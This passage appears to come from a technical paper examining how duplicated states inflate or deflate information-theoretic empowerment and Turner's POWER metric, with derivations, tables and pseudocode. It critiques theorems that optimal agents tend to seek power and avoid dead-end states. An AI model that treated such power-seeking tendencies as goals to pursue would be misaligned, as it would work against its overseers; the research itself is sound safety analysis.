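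Splitting every state in the model into k copies is safer. A state with count n in the base model then has a count between 1 + k(n − 1) and kn, since the agent can reach every copy of the other n − 1 states. A state that started with a higher count than another therefore keeps a higher count. Two states that started with equal counts can still end up with different ones, because an agent that can return to a state may return to any of its k copies, while an agent that leaves for good occupies only one.

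Modellers are unlikely to get such even duplication by accident. The unread variable for Pac-Man's direction, for instance, multiplies only the "game over" states.

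## Measuring empowerment before and after the split

After the split, empowerment at s0 can stay at 1 bit, rise slightly or grow without limit, depending on who selects the copy and whether the channel ends at raw states or at observations. Over several steps, the result also depends on which published definition of empowerment one uses.

### When the agent chooses the copy

After an agent-chosen split, s0 has k + 1 actions, and each leads to a different raw state. The world is deterministic, so the capacity from action to raw state is the logarithm of the number of reachable raw states, log₂(k + 1). That is 1.585 bits for two copies and 9.97 bits for a thousand.

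The capacity from action to observation stays at 1 bit because the agent can still produce only two observations. To reach that capacity, it must choose a with probability 1/2, but it can divide the other half among b1 to bk in any way. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) likewise count "options" (policies an agent follows until it decides to stop) as one if they always lead to the same state. Their experiments compare final observations, but they recommend using the environment's final states in general. In a model with copies, using states would raise the score from 1 bit to log₂(k + 1).

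Writers can easily switch between the two versions without noticing. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) present the 2005 definition by Klyubin and colleagues as a capacity from actions to the last observation. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) attributes to the same source a capacity from actions to the last state. For s0 with a thousand copies, the first formula gives 1 bit and the second gives almost 10.

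Measuring empowerment on observations works only if the formula keeps the maximum over action probabilities. Giving every action the same probability is much easier to compute, but it can underestimate empowerment. Jung and colleagues describe an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same outcome. Equal probabilities give about 0.05 nats (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), but the agent can choose between two distinct outcomes, so its empowerment is 0.69 nats. Equal probabilities would also spoil the test, because in the agent-chosen split with a thousand copies, the agent would choose *a* only once in 1,001 times, and the score on observations would fall from 1 bit to 0.011.

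### Edits that make no difference to any goal

In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) found the same inflation in a measure of their own. They ask which concepts an agent should keep in its internal model of the world, and score the agent's situation by "representational empowerment". This measure treats edits to the agent's own model, such as adding or removing a concept, as the inputs to a channel and the resulting models as the outputs.

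Suppose the agent has n possible edits, each producing a different model, but all n models let it achieve the same goals. The capacity from edits to models is log n, so eight edits give 3 bits. Dai and colleagues replace each model with its goal signature, a list of which goals the agent achieves when it plans with that model. All n signatures are identical, so the capacity from edits to signatures is zero.

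Their proof that this replacement cannot raise the score uses the data-processing inequality. The edit affects the signature only through the model, so the signature can't carry more information about the edit than the model does. The same argument applies to observations. Each is a function of the raw state, so empowerment on observations is never higher than empowerment on raw states.

A goal signature is not quite an observation map, because two models with the same signature might look different to someone who can read the agent's memory. In that case, the agent controls something observable that is irrelevant to its goals.

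Dai and colleagues also ran simulations in which an agent could choose whether to observe the effects of its experiments on a scale with two, four or eight levels. They varied which setting was the most reliable, but ordinary empowerment was always highest with eight levels, because it grows with the number of levels. When four levels were the most reliable, agents guided entirely by ordinary empowerment recovered the causal links in new tasks less well than agents choosing at random. Their average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding true links without reporting false ones, was 0.12, against 0.37 for random choice. Unlike duplicated states, the eight levels mark real differences, such as that between a temperature of 3 and a temperature of 4. The problem is similar, though, because dividing the outcomes more finely raises the score whether or not it helps the agent.

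### When chance chooses the copy

In the chance split, the agent again has only the two actions a and b. Let p be the probability that it picks a, and let h(p) be the entropy of a choice between outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p. The uncertainty about the raw state is h(p) + (1 − p) log₂ k, because picking b leads to one of k copies at random. Once the action is known, the remaining uncertainty is (1 − p) log₂ k. The difference is h(p), as in the base model, so the score is still 1 bit, whether it is computed from raw states or observations.

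This holds for more than even odds. Let X be the action, S the raw state that follows, and C the class of S, which here means "A" or "some copy of B". Learning S amounts to learning C first and then learning which copy it is, so the information splits into two parts:

I(X; S) = I(X; C) + I(X; S | C).

The last term is the information that the copy gives about the action once the class is known. Suppose the copies within each class occur in a fixed ratio that does not depend on the action:

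P(S | C, X) = P(S | C).

Then the copy gives no further information about the action, so the last term is zero. The two mutual informations are therefore equal for every distribution over actions, and so are their maxima. This also holds if the ratio is 90 to 10 instead of 50 to 50, as long as it is the same for every action that can lead to the class.

The proof doesn't depend on the copies looking alike, so it also covers visible random detail. Gregor and colleagues tested their method on pairs of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The agent could raise or lower either digit by one, wrapping around from 9 to 0, and the environment then picked a random image of the chosen digit. There were 3.6 billion (60,000²) possible pairs of images but only 100 pairs of digits, and the agent wasn't told which images showed the same digit. With ten actions, just enough to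 reach any pair of digits from any other, it achieved an empowerment of 4.6 nats, which corresponds to about 99.5 distinguishable outcomes.

A fixed ratio is sufficient but not necessary for empowerment to stay the same after the split. Suppose the chance split with k = 2 has a third action that leads to A or to B1 with probability 1/2 each. The ratio is no longer fixed, because this action can lead to B1 but not B2. But an agent trying to maximise the information would never use such an unreliable action, so the capacity is still 1 bit on both raw states and observations.

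### Partial control over the copy

Many cases lie between the two splits. Let k = 2, and let actions b1 and b2 each reach their intended copy with probability 1 − e and the other copy with probability e. Action a still always leads to A.

By symmetry, the best distribution gives b1 and b2 the same probability. (Swapping them does not change the information, and averaging two equally good distributions never lowers it.) If the agent picks a with probability q, then

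I(X; S) = h(q) + (1 − q)(1 − h(e)).

The first term is the choice between A and B. The second is what the agent can convey through the choice of copy, at 1 − h(e) bits each time it goes to B. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives (1 − q)/q = 2^(1 − h(e)), and substituting this back gives

capacity = log₂(1 + 2^(1 − h(e))).

The expression inside the logarithm is the effective number of outcomes. A counts as one outcome, and the two copies together count as between one and two.

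| Error rate e | Capacity to the raw state | Capacity to the observation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.585 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.01 | 1.532 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 1.290 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.25 | 1.097 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.4 | 1.015 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

This is the agent-chosen split at e = 0 and the chance split at e = 0.5. The capacity rises again beyond e = 0.5, reaching 1.585 bits at e = 1, because an action that always leads to the wrong copy is as informative as one that always leads to the right one.

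The inflation shrinks quickly as the actions become less reliable, but with many copies it can still be large. Suppose there are a thousand copies and each action reaches its intended copy nine times in ten, with errors spread evenly over the rest. The same calculation gives about 8.5 bits, so a modeller can't assume that a little randomness in the transitions will keep the inflation small.

### Definitions that disagree over several steps

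Over several steps, the agent may be able to see what has happened so far and respond to it, and researchers have defined empowerment differently to handle this. These versions all give 1 bit in the base model but give different values after the redraw split. With two steps and k = 2, for example, an agent that draws a copy at the first step can keep it (action a) or draw again (action b) at the second.

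**Fixed sequences, final state.** In the original definition, the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance, and only the final state counts. Of the four sequences here, aa and ab end in A, ba draws a copy and keeps it, and bb draws twice. Both ba and bb end in B1 or B2 with probability 1/2 each. Because the ratio of B1 to B2 is fixed, the score is 1 bit.

**Reactive strategies, final state.** Gregor and colleagues let the agent choose a strategy, meaning a rule for responding to what it sees. An agent that wants B1 can stay there if it draws B1 and draw again if it draws B2. It ends in B1 with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and an agent that wants B2 can do equally well. This is the partial-control case with e = 1/4, so the score is log₂(1 + 2^(1 − h(1/4))), or about 1.097 bits. Strategies that ignore the copy don't raise the score, because they end in each copy half the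 time, and the agent could get the same result by tossing a coin to choose between the two strategies above.

**Directed information, whole path.** The remaining version of empowerment scores the whole path. It uses directed information because ordinary mutual information also counts the world's influence on the agent when the agent reacts to the world.

The chance split shows the problem. Suppose a random draw puts the agent in a copy that it can never leave. At the second step, the agent takes action a if it is in B1 and action b if it is in B2. These actions have no effect, but they reveal which copy the agent is in. If the agent also picks A a third of the time, the mutual information between its actions and its path is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. This is the same value as if the agent had chosen the copy itself, even though its second action only reported the result of the draw.

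Directed information removes this. It goes through the path one step at a time and asks how much the actions so far reveal about the next state, given the states already seen. For two steps, with actions X₁ and X₂ leading to states S₁ and S₂, it is

I(X₁; S₁) + I(X₁, X₂; S₂ | S₁).

In the example, the second term is zero because S₂ always equals S₁. The first term is at most 1 bit, so the chance split passes the test. Abel and colleagues credit directed information to Massey (1990) and its use for empowerment to Capdepuy (2011). They also restate a conservation law, under which the mutual information between two sequences equals the sum of the directed information in each direction. In the example, the agent's actions carry h(1/3), or 0.918 bits, of information about its path, and the remaining 0.667 bits flow from the copy to the agent.

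In the redraw split the second term is no longer zero. Suppose the agent is in B1 and draws again with probability r. It ends up in B2 with probability r/2. The uncertainty about the next state is h(r/2), and a redraw leaves 1 bit of uncertainty even when the action is known, so the information is h(r/2) − r. This has its maximum at r = 2/5, where it equals log₂(5/4), or about 0.322 bits. The same holds in B2. If the agent goes to B with probability β at the first step, the total is

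h(β) + β log₂(5/4).

This expression has the same form as the one for partial control, and its maximum is log₂(1 + 5/4) = log₂(9/4) ≈ 1.170 bits, at β = 5/9.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the reactive score on the whole path is always at least as high as the versions that fix the sequence or use only the endpoint. The figures of 1, 1.097 and 1.170 are consistent with this.

If any of these versions uses observations instead of raw states, the score returns to 1 bit. An observer can see only A at both steps or B at both steps. Directed information never exceeds mutual information, which is at most 1 bit when there are only two possible paths. The agent reaches 1 bit by choosing A and B with equal probability.

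With two copies and two steps, the results are:

| Model | Fixed sequences, final state | Reactive, final state | Directed information, whole path | Any version, observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent-chosen split | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1 |
| Chance split | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Redraw split | 1 | 1.097 | 1.170 | 1 |

### Longer horizons

The small difference between 1.097 and 1.170 grows with the number of steps. An agent that aims for one copy over n steps fails only if every draw goes wrong, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. Its score on the final state is therefore log₂(1 + 2^(1 − h(2⁻ⁿ))), which never exceeds log₂ 3. On the whole path, each extra step in B adds another log₂(5/4) bits, and the score is log₂(1 + (5/4)ⁿ⁻¹), which has no upper limit.

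| Steps | Reactive, final state | Directed information, whole path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.097 | 1.170 |
| 3 | 1.246 | 1.358 |
| 5 | 1.454 | 1.783 |
| 10 | 1.578 | 3.079 |

After ten steps, the whole-path score corresponds to more than eight distinguishable outcomes, although the agent can only go to A or B. Most researchers have looked only at the end of the path. *The Journey is the Reward* (2019) compares several earlier methods and finds that all but one use final states or observations. Its own method treats two sequences of states as different even if they end in the same place.

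Hiding the label from the agent lowers the score of 1.097 bits to 1 but leaves the score of 1.170 bits unchanged. The best policy for the 1.170-bit score draws again with probability 2/5 in either copy, so the agent doesn't need to know which one it is in. This score is higher because the recorded path shows whether the label changed, and a change proves that the agent drew again. Removing the extra score therefore also requires removing the label from the outcomes that the measure counts.

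Abel and colleagues generalise directed information so that the actions and the outcomes can cover different stretches of time. For both actions but only the second outcome, the formula becomes I(X₁, X₂; S₂ | S₁). In the base model this is 0, because the first outcome determines the second. In the redraw split it should still be 0, but it rises to 0.322 bits when computed on raw states. Abel and colleagues define their measure on observations, however, and computed that way it stays at 0.

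### Scores at the copies themselves

A version that passes at s0 can still fail elsewhere. In the redraw split, even one-step empowerment on raw states is 0.322 bits at B1, although B scored 0 before the split and A still does. Salge and colleagues describe zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death. An agent that maximises empowerment would therefore avoid A and go to B, where it is equally stuck.

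The fixed-sequence version also fails here, although it gave the right answer at s0. From s0, the first draw is random, so drawing again leaves the odds the same. From B1, the agent starts in a known copy, and drawing again can move it to another.

Salge and colleagues also describe a form of empowerment for an agent that knows only its context, such as being somewhere in the north of a maze. It averages the effects of each action over the states the agent might be in. If the context is "some copy of B" and both copies are equally likely, staying and drawing again each lead to B1 or B2 with probability 1/2, so the one-step score is again 0. The whole-path score still fails over two steps, because the path includes the first copy and so shows whether the second differs from it.

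### Why fixed sequences are not a remedy

Fixed sequences do best at s0, which could be a reason to go back to them, but they ignore feedback, which can matter a lot. Gregor and colleagues found that feedback made a large difference in noisy environments, where an agent that can't react soon loses track of where it is. In a grid world of four rooms, 25 cells on a side, with a random push after every move, an agent following fixed sequences of 25 actions could reliably reach about 4.7 different states. An agent that could observe where it was as it moved could reach about 45.9. Salge and colleagues had expected that allowing for feedback would make little difference in most situations, while making the calculation much harder.

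They also built a grid in which some cells allow only horizontal moves and the others only vertical ones. A wrong move sends the agent to a corner from which it rarely escapes. Moves sometimes fail, so an agent that commits to a sequence in advance will soon make a wrong move. The fixed-sequence score is therefore low in the open part of the grid and highest in a narrow corridor, even though an agent that can see its position moves around the open part safely.

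The reactive agent's advantage in the redraw split is spurious only because B1 and B2 are the same outcome. Going back to fixed sequences would hide this error but introduce a worse one, because it would leave out real control that the agent has in these examples.

### Computing the scores with Blahut-Arimoto

Calculating empowerment for larger models requires a computer. The standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which takes a table P of outcome probabilities, with one row per action and one column per outcome. It starts with equal probabilities for all actions, then repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions whose outcome probabilities differ most from the average under the current action probabilities.

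```
capacity(P, tolerance):
    p(x) = 1 / (number of actions), for every action x
    repeat:
        for each outcome s:
            q(s) = sum over x of p(x) * P(s | x)
        for each action x:
            d(x) = sum over s of P(s | x) * ln( P(s | x) / q(s) )
                   (leaving out terms with P(s | x) = 0)
        lower = sum over x of p(x) * d(x)
        upper = largest d(x)
        if upper - lower < tolerance:
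            return lower / ln 2, upper / ln 2
        for each action x:
            p(x) = p(x) * exp( d(x) )
        divide every p(x) by their sum
```

Here q(s) is the overall probability of outcome s, and d(x) measures how far the outcomes of action x differ from that overall mixture. Every action must start with a positive probability, because the update leaves a zero probability at zero. The logarithm and the exponential must also use the same base, which is worth checking because Salge and colleagues adopt base-2 logarithms but write the update with exp. The code works in nats and converts to bits at the end.

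The score on observations comes from a table in which the columns of all states that look the same are added together. Running the algorithm on this table and on the original gives the two scores to compare.

The partial-control case with e = 0.1 is a convenient check on the code. When each action has probability 1/3, all three states are equally likely. The value of d is 1.585 bits for a and 1.116 bits for b1 and b2, so the lower bound is 1.272 bits and the upper bound is 1.585 bits. The update assigns probability 0.409 to a and 0.295 to each of b1 and b2. On the next pass, all three values of d are 1.290 bits, so the bounds meet and the algorithm stops at the figure in the table above, though most channels take more passes.

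When empowerment is measured over several steps, only the table changes. Each row is an action sequence if sequences are fixed, or a strategy if strategies are reactive and the outcome is the final state. For the two-step redraw split, the strategy table has five rows that matter, one for going to A and four for the possible responses to B1 and B2. The number of strategies grows very quickly with the number of steps.

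*Extension of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm for maximizing directed information* (Naiss and Permuter, 2010) gives a method that optimises the agent's choices one step at a time, working backwards from the last. The method gives information per step, so its result for the two-step redraw split would be 0.585, which has to be doubled to get 1.170. For n steps, each pass takes on the order of n² × (number of actions × number of outcomes)ⁿ operations. With two actions and three outcomes, that is already about six billion operations for ten steps.

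### How much error to tolerate

Jung and colleagues stop the algorithm when the estimate changes by less than a chosen amount from one pass to the next. This is common practice, but a small change may only mean that the algorithm is converging slowly. Naiss and Permuter instead stop when the gap between an upper and a lower bound on the capacity is small enough, as the code above does. The true capacity lies between the two bounds, so the error cannot exceed the gap.

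When comparing two models whose gaps are both below ε, the capacities must differ if the lower bounds differ by more than ε. A smaller difference between the lower bounds could mean a small change in capacity or none.

The right tolerance ε depends on how small an influence over the copy one wants to detect. Near e = 0.5, the partial-control formula exceeds 1 bit by about 1.44 × (0.5 − e)². The excess is 0.0036 bits at e = 0.45 and 0.00014 bits at e = 0.49. A tolerance of 0.001 bits would detect the first and miss the second. A tolerance of one millionth of a bit would detect both, and adds almost no computation for models this small.

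## Measuring POWER when every copy draws its own reward

POWER fails the test when every copy draws its own reward, and its score can be too high or too low. In the base model, the score at s0 is the average of max(R(A), R(B)), which is 2/3 with uniform rewards. After a state is split, drawing a reward for each state gives each copy its own reward. One can object to this because the copies are indistinguishable.

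### When the agent chooses the copy

After an agent-chosen split, the agent picks the best of k + 1 final states and stays there. The discount rate cancels as it did in the base model, so

POWER(s0) = E[max(R(A), R(B1), …, R(Bk))].

The largest of k + 1 uniform draws is at most x with probability xᵏ⁺¹, so its average is

∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ⁺¹) dx = 1 − 1/(k + 2) = (k + 1)/(k + 2).

For k = 1 this is the old score of 2/3. Two copies give 3/4 and a thousand give 0.999, close to the maximum of 1, although the agent has gained only a choice of labels.

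Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves two results that help explain the rise. If all states draw independently from the same distribution, POWER can't exceed the expected maximum of as many draws as the model has states. Adding copies therefore raises this ceiling. With uniform rewards, it is 3/4 for the three states of the base model and 1,002/1,003 for the model with a thousand copies.

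The other result covers deterministic environments in which, at every step, the states the agent might be in all lead to the same next states or are all absorbing. There,

POWER(s) = (1 − γ) × (m₁ + γm₂ + γ²m₃ + …),

where mₜ is the expected maximum of as many draws as there are raw states the agent can be in after exactly t steps. In these environments, POWER depends only on the discount rate, the reward distribution and a series of reachable-state counts. It is no surprise that it fails where the count failed.

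Letting the agent choose between two copies of B also has the same effect on the score as leaving B whole and giving it the larger of two uniform draws as its reward. Turner works through a similar case with three options. Two have uniform rewards, and the third has a reward below v with probability v², as the larger of two uniform draws would. POWER is 4/5, the same as for four uniform options. So the score can rise because an agent has more options or because one of its options tends to have a higher reward, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

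### When chance chooses the copy

In the chance split, the agent can't pick the best copy. If it goes to B, its expected reward is M, the mean of the k copies' rewards, so POWER at s0 is the average of max(R(A), M).

Start with a fixed value m for the mean. With probability m, R(A) is below m and the agent takes m. Otherwise it takes R(A), which is then (1 + m)/2 on average. The total is

m × m + (1 − m) × (1 + m)/2 = (1 + m²)/2.

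This leaves the average of M². The mean of k uniform draws has average 1/2 and variance 1/(12k), so the average of M² is 1/4 + 1/(12k), and

POWER(s0) = 1/2 + (1/2) × (1/4 + 1/(12k)) = 5/8 + 1/(24k).

At k = 2 this is 31/48, or about 0.646, and it keeps falling towards 5/8.

| Number of copies | Agent-chosen split | Chance split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.646 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.629 |
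| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.625 |

A formula in Turner's dissertation confirms the 31/48. When the options have independent rewards, the probability that the best of them is below v is the product of the separate probabilities. For A this probability is v. For the mean of two copies it is 2v² up to v = 1/2 and 1 − 2(1 − v)² above that. The area under the product from v = 0 to v = 1 is 17/48, so the average value of the best option is 1 − 17/48 = 31/48.

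Letting the agent choose its copy raises the score, while letting chance choose lowers it. Suppose the rewards are 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B1 and 0.9 for B2. An agent that chooses its copy gets 0.9. If chance chooses, going to B is worth 0.55 on average, slightly more than going to A. In the base model, B has a single reward. If that reward is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9, the agent goes to A for 0.5 in the first case and to B for 0.9 in the second, averaging 0.7. The agent does better when it chooses its copy because it takes the maximum over more draws, and worse under a chance split because B's draws are averaged, so it can't avoid the bad one without giving up the good one.

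Splitting both A and B by chance makes this worse. With two copies of each, POWER at s0 is 37/60, or about 0.617. As the number of copies grows, the mean reward across each set of copies approaches 1/2, and POWER at s0 approaches 1/2 too, the same as at a dead end. The agent still decides whether the world ends up looking like A or like B, but POWER no longer reflects that choice.

Turner and colleagues also define a variant of POWER for agents that aren't optimal, using the best policy the agent knows about for each reward function. In the agent-chosen split, an agent might know that b1 to bk lead to the copies but not which action leads to which copy. It then has to pick one at random, so its score is 5/8 + 1/(24k), the same as in the chance split. An agent that knows only about a and b1 scores 2/3. If it then learns about b2, its score rises to 3/4, even though it has only found another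 way to get the same thing. The variant sensibly answers the worry that people "can" win the lottery because some ticket will win, but it doesn't fix the problem with copies.

### Other reward distributions

The fall in the chance split does not depend on uniform rewards. For any number a and any numbers b₁ to bₖ,

max(a, average of the bᵢ) ≤ average of max(a, bᵢ).

This holds because max(a, x) is a convex function of x. Its graph is flat up to a and then rises in a straight line, so a line between two points on the graph never passes below it. If a is the reward of A and the bᵢ are the rewards of the copies, then the left side, averaged over all draws, is POWER at s0 after the chance split. The average of the right side is POWER in the base model, provided each copy's reward has the same distribution as B's had and is related to A's reward in the same way. The rewards don't have to be independent.

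The inequality is strict only if R(A) sometimes falls strictly between the lowest and highest rewards among the copies. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Then R(A) can never fall strictly between two other rewards, and POWER is 3/4 both before and after the chance split. A researcher who tested only the chance split with such rewards would conclude that POWER passes. The agent-chosen split still reveals the problem, because it raises the score to 7/8 with two copies. A chance split also leaves the score unchanged if A always beats every copy or always loses to every copy, because the agent's best choice is then always the same.

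The argument fails if the copies draw their rewards from a better distribution than B did, since the higher reward for going to B can then raise POWER on its own. It also fails if the agent can respond to the copy it lands in, since going to B may then be worth more than the average of the copies' rewards.

### When the agent can draw again

In the redraw split, the agent can leave a bad copy and try for a better one, but it receives a low reward in the meantime. How much switching helps depends on the discount rate.

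Let k = 2, and call the higher of the copies' two rewards H and the lower one L. An agent in the better copy stays there and gets H at every step. An agent in the worse copy should always draw again, because it can't do worse than L. Let v be the value of being in the worse copy, multiplied by 1 − γ so that it is on the same scale as a single reward. The agent gets L now and is then in either copy with probability 1/2, so

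v = (1 − γ)L + γ(H + v)/2, which gives v = (2(1 − γ)L + γH)/(2 − γ).

From s0, action b leads to each copy with probability 1/2, so it is worth

(H + v)/2 = αH + (1 − α)L, where α = 1/(2 − γ).

The weight α is the share of the agent's discounted time in B that it spends in the better copy. It is close to 1/2 for an agent that cares only about the next step and approaches 1 for a very patient one.

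As in the chance split, POWER at s0 is the average of (1 + m²)/2, now with m = αH + (1 − α)L. For two uniform draws, H² averages 1/2, L² averages 1/6, and HL averages 1/4, because it is just the product of the two draws. Putting these in gives

POWER(s0) = 1/2 + (1 + α + α²)/12.

The copies' own POWER changes too. B1 is equally likely to be the better or the worse copy. If it is the better one, the agent's future rewards are worth H, which averages 2/3. If it is the worse one, they are worth αH + (1 − α)L, which averages (1 + α)/3. POWER at B1 is the average of these two values, 1/2 + α/6.

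| Discount rate γ | POWER at s0 | POWER at B1 or B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 0.646 | 0.583 |
| 0.1 | 0.650 | 0.588 |
| 0.382 | 0.667 | 0.603 |
| 0.5 | 0.676 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.728 | 0.652 |
| 0.99 | 0.748 | 0.665 |
| Approaching 1 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| Base model, any γ | 0.667 | 0.500 (at B) |

So the same two copies lower the score of an impatient agent and raise the score of a patient one. The redraw split's score ranges from 31/48 for the most impatient agent, the same as the chance split, to 3/4 for the most patient, the same as the agent-chosen split. It crosses 2/3 where α² + α = 1, at α ≈ 0.618, or γ ≈ 0.382. Someone who tested POWER only at that discount rate would see no change at s0, so it makes sense to try several rates.

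More copies widen the range. With very many copies, the agent keeps drawing until it finds a reward above a cutoff w, which is also the value of a draw. The first draw averages 1/2, and the option to leave a copy with a reward below w adds γw²/2. Solving w = 1/2 + γw²/2 gives w = (1 − √(1 − γ))/γ. At γ = 0.9, the cutoff is 0.760 and POWER at s0 is (1 + w²)/2, or 0.789. If the agent could choose among equally many copies, POWER at s0 would be close to 1. The crossing point moves up to γ ≈ 0.464.

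The scores at the copies matter because Turner and colleagues define one action as seeking more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER. In the agent-chosen and chance splits, all the copies are dead ends with POWER 1/2, the same as A, so no action at s0 seeks more POWER than any other. In the redraw split, b seeks more POWER than a at every discount rate, including those at which the split lowers the score of s0. An agent that chose the action that seeks the most POWER would go to B, where it can only change an invisible label.

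### How often heading for B is optimal

To measure how often the agent would want to go to B, which POWER doesn't do, Turner and colleagues use the probability that an action is optimal for a randomly drawn reward function.

If B is split into k copies, the agent chooses among them, and rewards are continuous, then A is the best final state only if its draw is the highest of k + 1. Each draw is equally likely to be the highest, so the agent heads for a copy of B with probability k/(k + 1). This probability rises from 1/2 with one copy to 2/3 with two and 0.999 with a thousand.

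The chance split leaves this probability at 1/2. If the copies have mean reward m, a uniform R(A) is below m with probability m, and m averages 1/2. The same holds for any continuous distribution that is symmetric about its middle, because reflecting every reward about that middle swaps the cases where B is better with those where A is better. It doesn't hold for skewed distributions. For example, if every reward is the larger of two uniform draws, the probability of heading for B falls to 17/36 (about 0.47) with two copies and approaches 4/9 as the number of copies grows.

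In the redraw split with two copies and uniform rewards, the probability of heading for B is the average of αH + (1 − α)L, or (1 + α)/3. It ranges from 1/2 for an agent with no patience to 2/3 for one with unlimited patience. At γ ≈ 0.382, POWER at s0 is the same as before the split, but the probability of heading for B has risen to 0.54. For smaller γ, the split lowers POWER while making the agent more likely to head for B.

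So we can't use a change in POWER score, or the lack of one, to infer whether the copies have affected behaviour. Turner and colleagues make a related point with an environment that has no copies. Going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going northeast to one with POWER 2/3, but north is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

### The theorems on larger sets of options

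The best-known results about POWER are theorems by Turner and colleagues that agents tend to favor larger sets of options. An option here is a record of how much discounted time the agent spends in each state under some policy. Roughly, a state s has at least as many options as s′ if swapping state names can turn the options at s′ into some or all of those at s.

In that case, the theorem implies that s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most versions of any bounded reward distribution. Here "most" means that, among all the distinct versions produced by permuting which states get which rewards, at least as many give s more POWER than s′ as give it less. If s also has an option left over that is worth choosing for some reward function, the same claim with s and s′ swapped is false. When all states draw independently from the same distribution, permuting them leaves the distribution unchanged,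 so there is only one version and s has at least as much POWER as s′.

State p leads only to A, and state q leads only to B. In the base model, each has one option, and swapping p with q and A with B turns either option into the other. The theorem therefore applies in both directions and ranks neither state above the other. After an agent-chosen split of B, q has k options. One matches p's only option and the others have no match, so q now has more POWER than p for most versions of every distribution, in the sense above. Direct calculation with uniform rewards also gives q more POWER, k/(k + 1) compared with 1/2 for p. The theorem is correct about POWER, but anyone who reads it as a theorem about control will wrongly conclude that q offers more control, when both states lead to a fixed outcome.

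After a chance split, q has a single option, which spreads the agent's expected time evenly over the copies. No renaming can turn "always in A" into this option, so the theorem doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in an environment can make their conditions hard to meet. There is also no general tendency in this case. If one state has reward 1 and all others have 0, q has more POWER in k of the placements and p in only one. If one state has reward 0 and all others have 1, p has more POWER in k placements and q in only one.

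By a companion theorem, agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend not to settle in any given absorbing state, and this tendency is strict if they could settle in at least three states. The base model has only two such states, so agents favour neither A nor B. Splitting B into B1 and B2, with the agent choosing between them, adds a third, so agents then tend to avoid A.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) quantify the tendency in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. If a set of outcomes contains n separate stand-ins for another set, then at least n times as many permutations of a reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Agent-chosen copies satisfy the condition exactly, because swapping A with B1 leaves the other copies where they are. So for any reward function, at least k/(k + 1) of its permutations make heading for a copy at least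 as good as heading for A. Turner and Tadepalli also prove the result for agents that choose at random among good enough outcomes, agents that only lean towards high rewards, and agents that minimise reward, so the copies remain a problem when a more realistic agent replaces the optimal one.

Their introductory example is a simplified Pac-Man with three outcomes, in which the player dies to a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. If the outcomes have different rewards, four of the six permutations of those rewards favour eating fruit. Adding the unread variable for the player's last direction splits "game over" into four copies that the agent can choose between. With six outcomes, two thirds of the permutations favour dying, which reverses the conclusion that agents tend to stay alive.

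Turner and Tadepalli avoid this problem in their main application, the video game Montezuma's Revenge. They ask whether agents tend to leave the first room, and they assign rewards to what is on the screen after 1,000 steps instead of to the underlying state, so two states with the same screen count once. Their result still depends on how finely the screen divides outcomes, although those outcomes at least differ visibly. For example, they say there are many more screens outside the first room partly because more point totals are possible there.

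Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about real agents by counting permutations. Suppose someone could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most permutations of that person's values favour a crime, and adding more crimes to the list increases the majority, but this hardly makes the person more likely to have criminal values. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely in practice than others. The outcomes in Thorstad's example are different from one another, but copies make the objection stronger, because a modeller can use them to create as large a majority as they like without adding anything for an agent to want.

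### Where POWER does better than empowerment

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues compare POWER with empowerment and argue that POWER gives better answers. Besides the problem of horizons, they describe two environments where the agent passes through one of several black states and later reaches a red one. In one environment, the agent can choose the black and red states independently. In the other, choosing the best black state can mean giving up the best red one. Empowerment over any fixed number of steps is the same in both, because it depends only on where the agent can be at the end of those steps. POWER is higher where the choices are independent, because it also includes rewards along the way.

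This is an advantage over empowerment in its original form, though according to the appendix, scoring whole trajectories could repair empowerment. The comparison doesn't cover duplicated states, where empowerment computed on raw states has the same problem as POWER when the agent chooses between copies. But empowerment passes the chance split at s0, which POWER with uniform rewards fails.

### One reward for the whole class

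All these changes disappear if the copies share a single reward. Suppose R(B1) = … = R(Bk) = R, where R is one uniform draw, independent of R(A). Choosing the best copy gives R, landing in a random copy gives R, and moving between copies gives R at every step. In all three splits, at every discount rate,

POWER(s0) = E[max(R(A), R)] = 2/3.

Each copy again has POWER 1/2, and heading for B is optimal with probability 1/2. The transitions are the same as before, so the separate rewards caused the errors.

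Making the copies share a reward fixes the score but not the theorems about most permutations, because permuting the rewards can separate the copies again. With two copies there are four raw states, and a permutation can move the shared reward to any of the six pairs of states. Only one of the six resulting versions keeps B1 and B2 together. In the agent-chosen split, A and B are equally likely to be optimal in that version, but B is more likely to be optimal in each of the other five. Most versions therefore still favour the copies, even though the original distribution favours neither A nor B.

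### Estimating POWER by sampling rewards

In larger models, there is usually no formula to solve by hand, but one can estimate POWER by drawing reward functions at random:

```
estimate_power(model, s, discount, n):
    total = 0
    repeat n times:
        draw a reward R(x) for every raw state x
        compute the optimal value V(s) for these rewards
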